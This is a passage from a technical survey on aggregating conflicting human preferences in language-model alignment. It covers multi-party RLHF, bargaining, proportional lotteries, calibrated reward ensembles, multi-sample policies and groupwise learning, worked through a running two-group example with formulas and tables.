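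Drawing one group's favourite at random, with odds set by group size, seems the most defensible of these. It does not depend on the pre-training text and needs only the groups' sizes and their rewards, which the developer has to learn anyway. A uniform policy has no clear meaning for a real model, because most possible texts are gibberish and a list of sensible answers can contain any number of versions of each. A refusal favours the group that minds it less, even though it looks neutral. Nguyen and colleagues note that a better fallback strengthens a player's position. Groups would therefore have a reason to lobby over refusal rules or training data, in addition to any incentive to misreport their preferences.

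### Multi-party RLHF

With known utilities, the bargain is only an optimisation problem. In practice developers have to estimate the utilities from a limited number of comparisons, and a small error can turn a group's gain into a loss. Zhong and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2024 and revised it in 2026, study this problem for data in which every comparison carries the label of the party that made it. A party can be one person or a whole group. Their model gives party $g$ the reward

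$$r_g(x,y) = \theta_g\cdot\phi(x,y) + C_0, \qquad \theta_g = V a_g,$$

for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The vector $\phi(x,y)$ contains $D$ known features, for instance from the last layer of a pre-trained model, and $C_0$ is a fixed constant. The matrix $V$ is the same for every party and reduces the $D$ features to $k$ shared dimensions. Only the $k$ numbers in $a_g$ differ between parties. If the dimensions were something like bluntness and length, every party would judge answers on both but weigh them differently.

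The method first fits $V$ and all the $a_g$ together, by maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices. It then builds a confidence set around each party's estimate, which contains every parameter vector that is still plausible given the data. With $K$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, the radius of the set is proportional to

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac1n\left(k^2 + \frac{D\,k^2\log D}{K} + \log\frac{K}{\delta}\right)},$$

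where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Finally, the method scores each policy by the lowest Nash welfare that any plausible rewards would give it, and selects the policy with the highest score. This pessimism keeps a policy from winning just because the data say little about its responses.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times $C^*\Gamma$. The factor $C^*$ is large when the comparisons rarely cover responses like those the best policy gives. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Zhong and colleagues prove the same rate for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, so the choice between rules can rest on ethics rather than on how much data each needs. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $C^*\sqrt{k/n}$.

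The shared dimensions help only when there are many parties. With 4,096 features, estimating each party separately gives an error that scales with $\sqrt{4096/n}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, joint estimation with 5 shared dimensions replaces the 4,096 with about 130 when there are 1,000 parties, but with about 10,000 when there are 10, which makes the joint bound worse than the separate one. For a dispute between two or three blocs, the theory therefore gives no reason to expect shared structure to reduce the error.

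The main objective of Zhong and colleagues also differs slightly from Nash's, because it multiplies the rewards themselves, including $C_0$, instead of gains over a disagreement point. They choose $C_0$ large enough to make every reward positive, and acknowledge that different values can lead to different policies. Suppose both groups in the running example valued B at 0.45, and the model had to give one fixed response. With $C_0 = 1.5$, B has the larger product, at $1.95^2 \approx 3.80$ against $2.5 \times 1.5 = 3.75$ for A. With $C_0 = 3$, A has the larger product, at 12 against about 11.9. As $C_0$ grows, ranking policies by the product becomes more like ranking them by the sum of the rewards.

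The version in an appendix removes the arbitrary constant by using each party's gain over a reference policy. But the error bounds rely on every party's value staying well above zero, and these gains can be tiny. In the skewed example, group 1 gains only 0.029, so an error of 0.03 in its estimated gain could make it unclear whether the group gains at all.

The guarantees cover only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt. In the skewed example, no such policy improves on the reference for both groups on a single prompt. But over many similar prompts, a model could answer two thirds of them with A and the rest with B.

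The researchers tested the method in a small simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine responses. It came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate estimates did at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. They also fitted a single pooled reward, once weighting every comparison equally and once weighting every party equally. Both versions left a substantial gap even with the most data, so the gap came from losing the party labels and not just from unequal amounts of data. The simulation satisfies the method's assumptions by design, and the method has not yet been tested on a real language model.

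#### When a party's preferences form a cycle

A party with cyclic preferences has no utility to bargain over. For this case, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' winning margins for each pair of responses, weighting every party equally. They subtract an allowance for sampling error and solve the resulting zero-sum game for each prompt. The solution is a von Neumann winner, also called a maximal lottery. With $m$ responses, its worst margin against any rival falls below zero by at most an amount proportional to $m\sqrt{C^*/n}$, up to logarithms, where $C^*$ again measures coverage. In a simulation with three responses and two parties, this bound was above 1, the largest possible margin, even with 4,000 comparisons from the smaller party, but the actual error still shrank towards zero.

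This extension loses the protection that bargaining offers because it pools the groups again. In the running example with votes by ranking, equal weights make every average margin zero, so every policy is a von Neumann winner, including one that always answers A. If two parties have Bradley–Terry rewards, the winner is the response with the highest total reward. The method also rarely gives a response when every party likes another response at least as much, but only if each party's preferences are transitive in a strong sense. This condition excludes the cycles that motivated the method.

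All these results assume that parties keep the same preferences, answer honestly and are labelled correctly. Correct labelling is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice, since few people belong to a single well-defined group on every question.

### Changing the rule without retraining

Developers who train directly on a non-linear welfare rule have to retrain the model whenever they change the rule or the weights. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, reduce the problem to a series of ordinary weighted sums. They start from a target set of acceptable reward vectors,

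$$W = \Big\{z \ge 0 : \Big(\sum_i w_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \ge c\Big\}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

where $c$ is the required level of welfare. Each round finds the point of $W$ closest to the average reward vector so far. The direction towards that point supplies the weights for the next round, which finds the best policy for that weighted sum of rewards. The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all $T$ rounds. Its distance from the target set exceeds the smallest achievable distance by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, plus an error from limited data.

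Applying this method to the gains in the skewed example, with $c$ set to the best achievable Nash welfare, would make the weights settle near 70 to 30. Because the weights would still change between rounds, some rounds would select A and others B. The mixture would approach 66% A and 34% B, a split that fixed weights cannot produce.

The rounds take little compute if the developer has already trained a policy $\pi_i$ for each objective with the same KL penalty. The best policy for weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 is then proportional to $\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\lambda_i}$, so the developer can combine the existing models' probabilities as they generate text.

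Xiong and Singh tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using seven rounds and separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With $p = 0.5$ and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, their final policy was 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.103 for a fixed weighted combination of the same policies and 1.314 for direct training on the non-linear reward. They suspect that direct training did badly because it had to treat negative rewards as zero, which left nothing to learn from. For harmlessness and humour, their policy barely beat the fixed combination, at 0.720 against 0.723.

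The method minimises the distance to the target set, so these numbers are evidence that the optimisation works, but they don't measure whether people prefer the result. The objectives were also qualities of an answer rather than the interests of opposed groups. The theory does cover groups that weigh shared objectives differently, and it can aim either to satisfy every group's target or to minimise the combined shortfall. The Nash product is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, but the bound for training on newly collected comparisons contains a factor of $1/p$, so it gives no guarantee in that limit. As in multi-party RLHF, the rewards need a zero point. Xiong and Singh set it by assuming that every objective has the same known average reward under some baseline policy, so the developer again has to choose a baseline.

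## Answering in proportion to the groups

Bargaining settles a disagreement before the model answers, but a developer can also let the answers show the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views in one response. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user or developer specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

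*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer sets out the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for no change. A steerable model puts access for people with limited mobility first if told to. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, respectively, a distributional model gives them with those frequencies.

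The form of pluralism that suits a conflict depends mostly on whom the answer affects. Overton answers suit people who want advice and have time to weigh it, though Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance when weakly supported views get equal space. Steering works when the answer affects only the person asking, because different people can then get different answers. Neither helps when a model must give one short answer or take one action that affects everybody, such as removing a post from a shared forum. The remaining options are a lottery or a single collective policy, which Zhong and colleagues treat as a separate aim from all three forms of pluralism.

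Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional form mainly for simulating populations, for instance to pilot a survey. Using it to settle conflicts is more ambitious.

### Drawing one person at random

The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. In the running example, the model answers A 60% of the time and C 40%. A shift in group 1's share from 51% to 49% moves the policy by two percentage points instead of reversing it, and nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite.

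In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study models that choose between two options at a time, with utilities linear in known features. They prove that one model, by randomizing its choices, can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer does not have to train a model for each person.

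With only two responses, ordinary RLHF can produce this result. If the reference policy gives each response half the time and the KL penalty has strength $\tau = 1$, a 60–40 vote leads to a 60–40 policy, because $\pi \propto e^{r}$ reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities. With three or more responses, the developer needs to know how many people like each one best, and can't learn this from pooled comparisons.

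### What comparisons reveal about shares

If people vote according to their rankings, the running example's three 60% majorities could also come from a different population, in which 20% rank the responses A > B > C, 40% rank them B > A > C, and 40% rank them C > A > B. Random dictatorship would answer A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time for the original population, but A 20%, B 40% and C 40% of the time for the new one. Kim and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no method can implement random dictatorship from pooled comparisons alone.

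An obvious remedy is to ask people for their favourite, as surveys do. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on the shares of Americans who chose each answer to opinion questions. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's shares and the real ones was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the whole dataset before training. The side effects were hard to predict. For example, a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

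A model given the groups' shares must also sample from them accurately. Even when prompts stated the probabilities, the models in *Sample What You Say* (2026) had an error of 0.25 at the best temperature setting. Training reduced the error to 0.04 on one task and 0.03 on another.

Open-ended prompts come with no fixed list of answers to survey, so Kim and colleagues work from comparisons and infer limits on the shares. Everyone whose favourite is $y$ picks it in every comparison. The win rate of $y$ against any rival is therefore at least $w(y)$, the share of such people:

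$$w(y) \le u(y), \qquad u(y) = \min_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y').$$

In the running example, the limits are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for each of B and C. Any shares within these limits that add up to 1 fit the data, so A could be the favourite of 20% to 60% of people, and B could be the favourite of 0% to 40%. With more than three responses, some combinations within the limits may be impossible.

The method gives each response a probability proportional to its limit:

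$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

This policy gives each response a probability in proportion to the largest share of people whose favourite it could be, which makes the worst shortfall as small as the limits on those shares allow. Here it answers A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each. B gets 29% even though it is nobody's favourite, because the data are also consistent with some people liking it most.

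The limits hold only if people never vote against their favourite. With Bradley–Terry votes at $\beta = 1$, A wins just 47.7% of comparisons with B, so the method would give 47.7% as the upper limit on the share of people who like A best, although the true share is 60%. Even at $\beta = 5$, the limit is only 50.2%.

Another problem is that adding a paraphrase of a response can increase the total probability of giving that response. If a paraphrase of A is added to the list, and people choose between the two versions by coin toss, each version gets a limit of 0.5. Their combined probability is then 56%, up from 43% for A alone, and C falls from 29% to 22%. Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries do not have this weakness. It seems serious for language models because every answer can be worded in many ways.

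### Two axioms about favourites

Kim and colleagues state their aim as an axiom, population-proportional alignment. It requires

$$\pi(y) \ge \alpha\, w(y) \quad \text{for every } y,$$

with a positive $\alpha$ that may depend on the population. At $\alpha = 1$ the policy matches the shares exactly. RLHF and NLHF fail for every positive $\alpha$, because they can give a large group's favourite no probability at all. The proportional method guarantees $\alpha = 1/\sum_z u(z)$, which a developer can compute from the comparisons. In the running example this is 0.71, and with only two responses it is 1.

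The guarantee can be very weak when there are many responses. Suppose there are $M$ responses and every comparison comes out at 50%. The safest policy gives each response with probability $1/M$. But the same data fit a population in which half the people rank one response first and the other half rank it last. That response's share is $1/2$, so the policy gives it only $2/M$ of its share. No method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than this in every population. The guarantee is stronger in typical cases. In simulations with 20 responses and moderately varied rankings, the guaranteed level averaged 0.34.

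The other new axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits how probable a group can make its favourite by changing the rankings it reports. After any such change, the favourite's probability must be at most $\gamma w + (1-\gamma)$, where $w$ is the group's share of the population and $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. Only a group that makes up the whole population could therefore guarantee that its favourite is chosen.

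RLHF has no such limit. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of people rank three responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$, 45% rank them $y_2, y_1, y_3$, and 25% rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. RLHF always answers $y_1$. If the 45% pretend to like $y_1$ least, it always answers $y_2$, their favorite.

The proportional method satisfies the axiom with $\gamma = \tfrac12$, which would let a group of 40% raise the probability of its favourite to at most 70%. The proof contains a sharper bound, which is 40% for group 2 in the running example. Group 2 reaches this bound by claiming to like B least, which removes B and leaves A at 60% and C, its favourite, at 40%. This counts as a gain under the axiom, but group 2's utility falls from 0.49 to 0.40 because it valued B at 0.7. Both axioms depend only on each group's favourite, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge for proportionality.

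The method is also Pareto efficient in the sense that if everyone prefers one response to another, the worse one never gets more probability. The condition in bargaining is stronger because it compares whole policies. Both groups would prefer a policy that always answers B to the policy this method produces.

### A dial towards the majority

No rule can satisfy population-proportional alignment and also always choose a Condorcet winner. In a 60–40 vote between two responses, the first requirement gives the smaller side some probability and the second gives it none. Kim and colleagues therefore add an adjustable parameter $\kappa$:

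$$\pi(y) \propto u(y)\,e^{\kappa\, u(y)}.$$

At $\kappa = 0$ this is the proportional policy. As $\kappa$ grows, the probability moves to the response with the highest limit. If there is a Condorcet winner, its limit is above one half and all other limits are below one half, so its probability approaches 1. In the running example at $\kappa = 10$, the model answers A 85% of the time and B and C about 8% each. Increasing $\kappa$ reduces the probability of the compromise as well as that of the minority's favourite.

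Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off in film recommendations, using 100,000 comparisons drawn from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and NLHF won 78% and 77% of comparisons against a random choice of film, but both had a proportionality level $\alpha$ of zero. The proportional policy won 60% and had a level of 0.49. A group that misreported its ranking gained an average of 6.1 percentage points for its favourite under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and less than 0.1 under the new method at $\kappa = 1$.

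The results for language models are much weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of RLHF that needs no separate reward model:

| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Level $\alpha$, proportional | Level $\alpha$, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of ten colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
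| Expert or simple answers, 80–20 split | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers, 80–20 split | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The trained model scored lower on proportionality than a model that ignored the data and named each of the ten colours equally often, which would score at least 0.1. The other tests had two groups each, and the theory guarantees a level of 1 in that case. In the expertise test, the kind of answer one group preferred appeared at only 14% of its proper rate, hardly better than with DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the language model that classified the answers, and call the results initial evidence.

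### Reward models that split as people do

Another approach learns several reward functions at once and uses the split between them to represent the split among people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward function $r_j$ a weight $a_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble's predicted vote for $y$ over $y'$ is the total weight of the reward functions that score $y$ higher. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

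$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y) > r_j(y')] - P(y \succ y')\Big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the original model. The method needs no group labels, but it needs several annotators to judge each pair.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known win rates. Approximate calibration needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ reward functions, for the same reason that a small poll can represent a large population. If we draw $k$ people at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on any pair is at most $1/(4k)$, so with 25 people the typical error is at most 10 percentage points.

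Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets, fitting each new model to the errors left by the earlier ones. Two to four models were enough to beat any single reward function that always picks one response in a pair. That is a weak baseline, because in the running example it misses by 40 points on every pair, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, read as giving probabilities, misses by only about 3. The ensemble is useful mainly because each reward function can train its own policy with a coherent point of view. A developer can then show the policies' answers side by side, let users choose a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights. These three options correspond to the three forms of pluralism.

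Calibration does not solve the problem of hidden shares, because different ensembles can be calibrated to the same win rates. In the running example, one calibrated ensemble has two reward functions, which rank the responses as the two groups do. Another has three, which match the alternative population that produces the same win rates. Drawing a reward function from the ensemble and giving the answer it scores highest yields utilities of 0.60 for group 1 and 0.40 for group 2 with the first ensemble, and 0.48 and 0.68 with the second. Halpern and colleagues accept any calibrated ensemble, since the data cannot identify the true one. They note that learning people's favourites would require richer questions, such as which of several responses is best.

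They also show that a developer can drop extreme reward functions with a limited loss of calibration. A function counts as extreme if its rate of disagreement with a random person exceeds twice the lowest possible rate, plus a margin. The lowest possible rate here is 40%, so the threshold is at least 80%. Group 2's ranking would be kept, because it disagrees with a random person on 60% of pairs.

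### Proportion or compromise

Even when the shares are known exactly, both groups prefer B, which gives each a utility of 0.7, to the 60–40 lottery, which gives them 0.6 and 0.4. But population-proportional alignment gives "always B" the lowest possible score, because neither group's favourite ever appears. The lottery's average utility of 0.52 is also below the 0.60 from always answering A, because group 1 loses more in total than group 2 gains.

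The loss can be much larger. Suppose each of a hundred people has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and everyone values one other response at 0.9. A randomly drawn favourite gives each person 0.01 on average. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves that the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of options. For the Borda and Copeland rules, the bound on distortion is twice NLHF's and does not depend on the number of options.

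Real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied random dictatorship to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found that it lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare. But on kidneys and food, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt, not in what they wanted. On the chatbot data, random dictatorship left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random between the two answers, as did RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare.

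A voting rule can be proportional without ignoring compromises. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, study the Nash Lottery, which asks every person $i$ to rate each option and chooses probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_i \log\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)\, r_i(y)\Big).$$

This is the bargaining product with every person as a party and a fallback worth zero. In the running example, it makes the model always answer B. Without B, the model would answer A 60% of the time and C 40%. If B were worth the same to both groups, the model would sometimes answer B once that value exceeded 0.5, and always from 0.6 upwards. Heitzig and Simmons prove that the logarithm is the only function that gives each faction power in proportion to its size.

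They also propose MaxParC, in which people approve a compromise on condition that enough others do. Rating an option 70 means approving it if more than 30% of voters approve it. The method draws one ballot at random and, among the options that voter approves, picks the one with the most approval overall. If both groups give B a positive rating, everyone approves it and it is certain to win.

In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, voters' average satisfaction was 61% of the way from their worst option to their best under both methods, 57% under random dictatorship and about 67% under most majority rules. For the running example, the rules compare as follows:

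| Rule | A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, votes by ranking | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Kim and colleagues, $\kappa = 10$ | 85%, 8%, 8% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Kim and colleagues, $\kappa = 0$ | 43%, 29%, 29% | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Random dictatorship | 60%, 0%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Nash Lottery | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The proportional method does better than the lottery it is meant to imitate, but only because it lacks the information that nobody likes B best. The Nash Lottery uses more information because it is based on ratings instead of ranked votes. A pure lottery over favourites therefore makes most sense when there is no decent compromise, or when the developer cannot find out whether there is one.

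### Is a random answer fair to the person who gets it?

The lottery gives everyone's view equal weight before the draw, but each person then receives only one answer, and a member of group 2 gets the worst one 60% of the time. A random user gets their favourite answer 52% of the time, compared with 60% under majority rule. However, the lottery spreads favourable answers better between the groups.

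Luck evens out for people who ask often. Heitzig and Simmons compare a couple who toss a coin once to decide who will rule the household for good with a couple who toss one for each everyday decision. The second arrangement is fairer because each toss matters less and the wins balance over time. A member of group 2 who asks ten questions on which the groups disagree has a 0.6% chance of never getting the answer they prefer. With three questions, the chance is 22%. Someone who asks a single question about a dying parent's care has no later draw to make up for a bad one.

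The argument from averages also assumes that any of the answers would be acceptable. A model that mirrors a population repeats its common errors and prejudices as often as people in that population do. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the lottery to reasonable answers, but someone must then decide what is reasonable. They add that randomness is undesirable wherever a model's behaviour needs tight control. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population on highly contested questions. They see more use for random draws in story writing, image generation and recommendations, where variety is welcome in itself.

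Most users would not know that the model had chosen its answer at random. Under the 60–40 policy, two people who ask the same question get opposite answers 48% of the time, and each could mistake theirs for the model's considered advice. Telling them the shares would help, but an answer that explains how opinion is divided is already close to an Overton answer. The lottery also doesn't depend on who is asking, which wastes information when the answer affects only the user and the model can tell which group the user belongs to.

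## Offering several answers or a different answer to each group

In the running example, when an answer affects only the person who asked, a model that can tell the groups apart can answer A to group 1 and C to group 2. Everyone then gets a utility of 1, which no bargain or lottery over a single policy can achieve.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) compares aligning AI with people who disagree to a group choosing a restaurant. When the disagreement is strong, splitting up can be better than taking a minority somewhere they really dislike. Developers could likewise build several AI systems, either for groups they define beforehand, such as countries, or for groups that emerge from the feedback.

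Giving each group its own answer does not help when one decision applies to everyone. A city has one parking policy even if its residents consult different chatbots. Groups must also share rules on what a model refuses, because a model that helps one user make a weapon puts other people at risk. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) similarly argues that style, tone and level of detail may vary because they mainly affect the user, but that standards for factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties must be the same for everyone. Gârbacea would allow tailoring on value-laden topics only with safeguards, such as transparency and user control.

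Many cases lie between private and shared. Suppose each person loses $e$ times the share of the population that receives the answer this person likes least. If the model tailors its answers, group 1 (60% of people) receives A and group 2 (40%) receives C, so group 1's utility is $1-0.4e$ and group 2's is $1-0.6e$. Group 2 prefers B for everyone once $e$ exceeds 0.5, and group 1 does once $e$ exceeds 0.75. Between those values, the groups disagree about whether the model should tailor its answers.

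### Letting the user pick from several samples

To tailor an answer, a model has to know who is asking. Cai and Zheng study a method that avoids this: the model draws $k$ responses independently from one policy, and the user takes the one they like best. They call a policy robust at level $f(k)$ if

$$\min_{y'}\; P\big(\pi^{\otimes k} \succeq y'\big) \;\ge\; f(k),$$

where $\pi^{\otimes k}$ stands for the $k$ samples and a random member of the population judges. If the rival response $y'$ is also the user's favourite among the samples, the tie counts as a win for the samples. Universal alignment, their name for the ideal, means that $f(k)$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows. Any policy that gives every response some probability gets there eventually, but it may need about as many samples as there are responses.

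The best rate that any method can guarantee is $k/(k+1)$, which is 67% for two samples, 75% for three and 90% for nine. To see why, suppose there are $m$ responses and every possible ranking of them is equally common. A rival response that is missing from the samples beats all $k$ of them with probability at least $1/(k+1)$. Since there are only $k$ samples, some response appears among them at most $k/m$ of the time. A rival that always gives this response holds the win rate to at most

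$$\frac{k}{k+1}\Big(1+\frac1m\Big),$$

which approaches $k/(k+1)$ as the number of responses grows.

A policy that achieves this rate must sometimes give every response that is the favourite of more than $1/(k+1)$ of people. If it never gave one of them, a rival that always gave that response would win too often. Smaller groups are not guaranteed this. For example, a favourite shared by 10% of people is sure to appear sometimes only if $k$ is at least 10.

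The rate also makes the method look a little better than it is, because it compares $k$ answers with only one from the rival. Cai and Zheng prove that if the rival also draws $\ell$ samples from a fixed policy, the best general guarantee is $k/(k+\ell)$, which is again one half when $k = \ell$.

Showing the user more samples from an NLHF policy may not help at all. If the policy always gives the majority's favourite response, every sample is the same, so its guaranteed win rate stays at 51% when the majority is 51%, and at 60% in the running example with votes by ranking.

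### A game with one more player than samples

Cai and Zheng reach the optimal rate with a game between $k+1$ copies of the model. Each copy gives one response, and a copy wins if a random user strictly prefers its response to all $k$ others. If each copy were instead scored by its average win rate against one opponent at a time, the NLHF policy would already be an equilibrium.

Because the game treats all players alike, it has an equilibrium in which they all use the same policy $\pi^*$. The guarantee then follows in one line:

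$$\max_{y}\, P\big(y \succ (\pi^*)^{\otimes k}\big) \;\le\; P\big(\pi^* \succ (\pi^*)^{\otimes k}\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The first inequality holds because no player can gain by switching to another response. The second holds because the $k+1$ responses all come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the user's strict favourite. At most one of them can be, so a single rival response beats the $k$ samples at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

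The symmetric equilibrium meets this guarantee, but other policies can too. Suppose two thirds of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the model draws two samples. Always answering $y_1$ meets the standard of two thirds, although the other third never see their favourite. At the symmetric equilibrium, the model gives $y_1$ about 59% of the time, which guarantees a win rate of 89%. The equilibrium exceeds two thirds here because $k/(k+1)$ is the worst case over all populations.

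The game can also have useless asymmetric equilibria. If everybody prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and there are three players, two of them can answer $y_1$ while the third answers $y_2$. The third player always loses but gains nothing by switching to $y_1$, because the resulting tie doesn't count as a win. Training a single model against copies of itself avoids this outcome because the players stay identical.

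### Two samples in the running example

With two samples and votes by ranking, the symmetric equilibrium gives answers A, B and C probabilities of about 47%, 17% and 36%. The table compares this equilibrium with other ways of producing two answers. The last two columns give each group's expected utility when users pick the answer they prefer.

| Policy for each sample | A, B, C | Guaranteed win rate | Group 1 | Group 2 |
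|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always the compromise | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Random dictatorship | 60%, 0%, 40% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 47%, 17%, 36% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| One A and one C, every time | not independent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The equilibrium is better for both groups than always answering B, and no single answer can achieve this. It sometimes includes B because a user who doesn't get their favourite answer can then avoid their worst one.

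The last row shows the drawback of sampling answers independently. Showing A and C together satisfies everyone, but two independent draws from the equilibrium policy produce that pair only 34% of the time and the same answer twice 38% of the time. Cai and Zheng accept this drawback because a policy that chooses whole sets of responses must choose among up to $m^k$ sets and does not fit standard training. In the worst case, choosing whole sets does not improve on $k/(k+1)$. But when a dispute has a few clear sides, as this one does, filtering out repeated answers seems worthwhile.

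Voting theorists have studied fixed lists of this kind. A Condorcet winning set is a set of candidates such that no majority of voters prefers any one outside candidate to every member. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) proves that every election has such a set with at most six members, and *A few good choices* (2025) lowers the number to five. The second paper also shows that, for stricter standards, a list with length proportional to $1/\alpha$ is enough to ensure that at most a share $\alpha$ of people prefer any one outside candidate to everyone on the list. Fixed lists therefore do as well as random samples in general, up to a constant factor.

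### Finding the policy by self-play

Standard convex optimisation finds the best policy when the list of responses is short and the rankings are known, even though games with many players are often hard to solve. For one person and one rival response, let $x$ be the probability that a single sample is at least as good for that person as the rival. The probability that at least one of $k$ samples is at least as good as the rival is $1-(1-x)^k$, which is concave in the policy. Averaging over people and taking the worst case over rivals both preserve concavity.

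Training a language model requires a method that works from samples. Cai and Zheng give two guarantees. In the first, the copies of the model run a no-regret algorithm for $T$ rounds. For each prompt, the developer picks one of the $T$ past policies at random and draws all $k$ samples from it. The win rate then falls short of $k/(k+1)$ by at most the average regret, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. As with NLHF, the developer must store many versions of the model.

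The second guarantee avoids this by going back to two players, one showing $k$ samples and the other showing one. The developer can train a single model even though the players have different roles. If both use the same policy and ties are broken at random, the first player wins exactly $k/(k+1)$ of the time, whatever that policy is. A small change in the shared policy therefore leaves the win rate unchanged, so the two players' gradients must cancel. As a result, players that start from the same policy and learn by the same gradient method stay identical. With an algorithm called COMAL, the latest policy converges to an optimal one.

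The second result holds only in the limit, with no estimate of how many rounds training takes. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models, so the practical benefit is unknown. The developer also has to choose $k$ in advance. A policy trained for nine samples guarantees a win rate of 90% if the user reads all nine, but only 10% if the user reads one.

### Learning one policy for overlapping groups

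When the model is given the groups a user belongs to, it can tailor a single answer to them. If no groups overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately for each. But a user may be over 45, a parent and an expert, and those groups may want different answers. Training separately for every combination of $K$ groups could create up to $2^K$ training problems, each with very little data.

Brodkey and colleagues address this with groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which needs only one comparison per user. They measure success by exploitability. For a group $g$ and a policy $\pi$ that may depend on what the model knows about a user $x$, this is

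$$\mathrm{Expl}_g(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in g}\big[P_x(\pi' \succ \pi(x)) - P_x(\pi(x) \succ \pi')\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is a fixed policy that answers everyone in the same way. It is the largest margin by which the group would, on average, prefer some fixed policy. In the running example with votes by ranking, always answering A has an exploitability of 1 for group 2, the highest possible value. Answering A to group 1 and C to group 2 has an exploitability of 0 for each group and −0.4 for the population as a whole. The negative number means that every fixed policy loses to the tailored one.

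GLHF keeps a policy and a weight for each named group. When a user arrives, it mixes the policies of all the user's groups. It draws one response from the mixture and a different one at random, and the user chooses between them. GLHF then shifts the policy of each of the user's groups towards responses that are doing well. It also increases a group's weight if that group's policy appears to outperform the mixture. The deployed model averages the mixtures from all rounds.

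After $T$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group's exploitability is at most

$$8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T\,p_g}} + 8\,\frac{RH}{T\,p_g},$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the population. With $m$ responses, $R$ is $m-1$ under this sampling scheme and $m(m-1)/2$ if both responses in a pair are random. The factor $H$ grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, so naming many groups costs little. Naming small ones costs much more, because a group that is half as large needs twice as many comparisons in total for the same guarantee. In the running example, guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.1 for group 2 with 95% confidence takes about 270,000 comparisons. If group 2 were only 1% of the population, it would take about 11 million.

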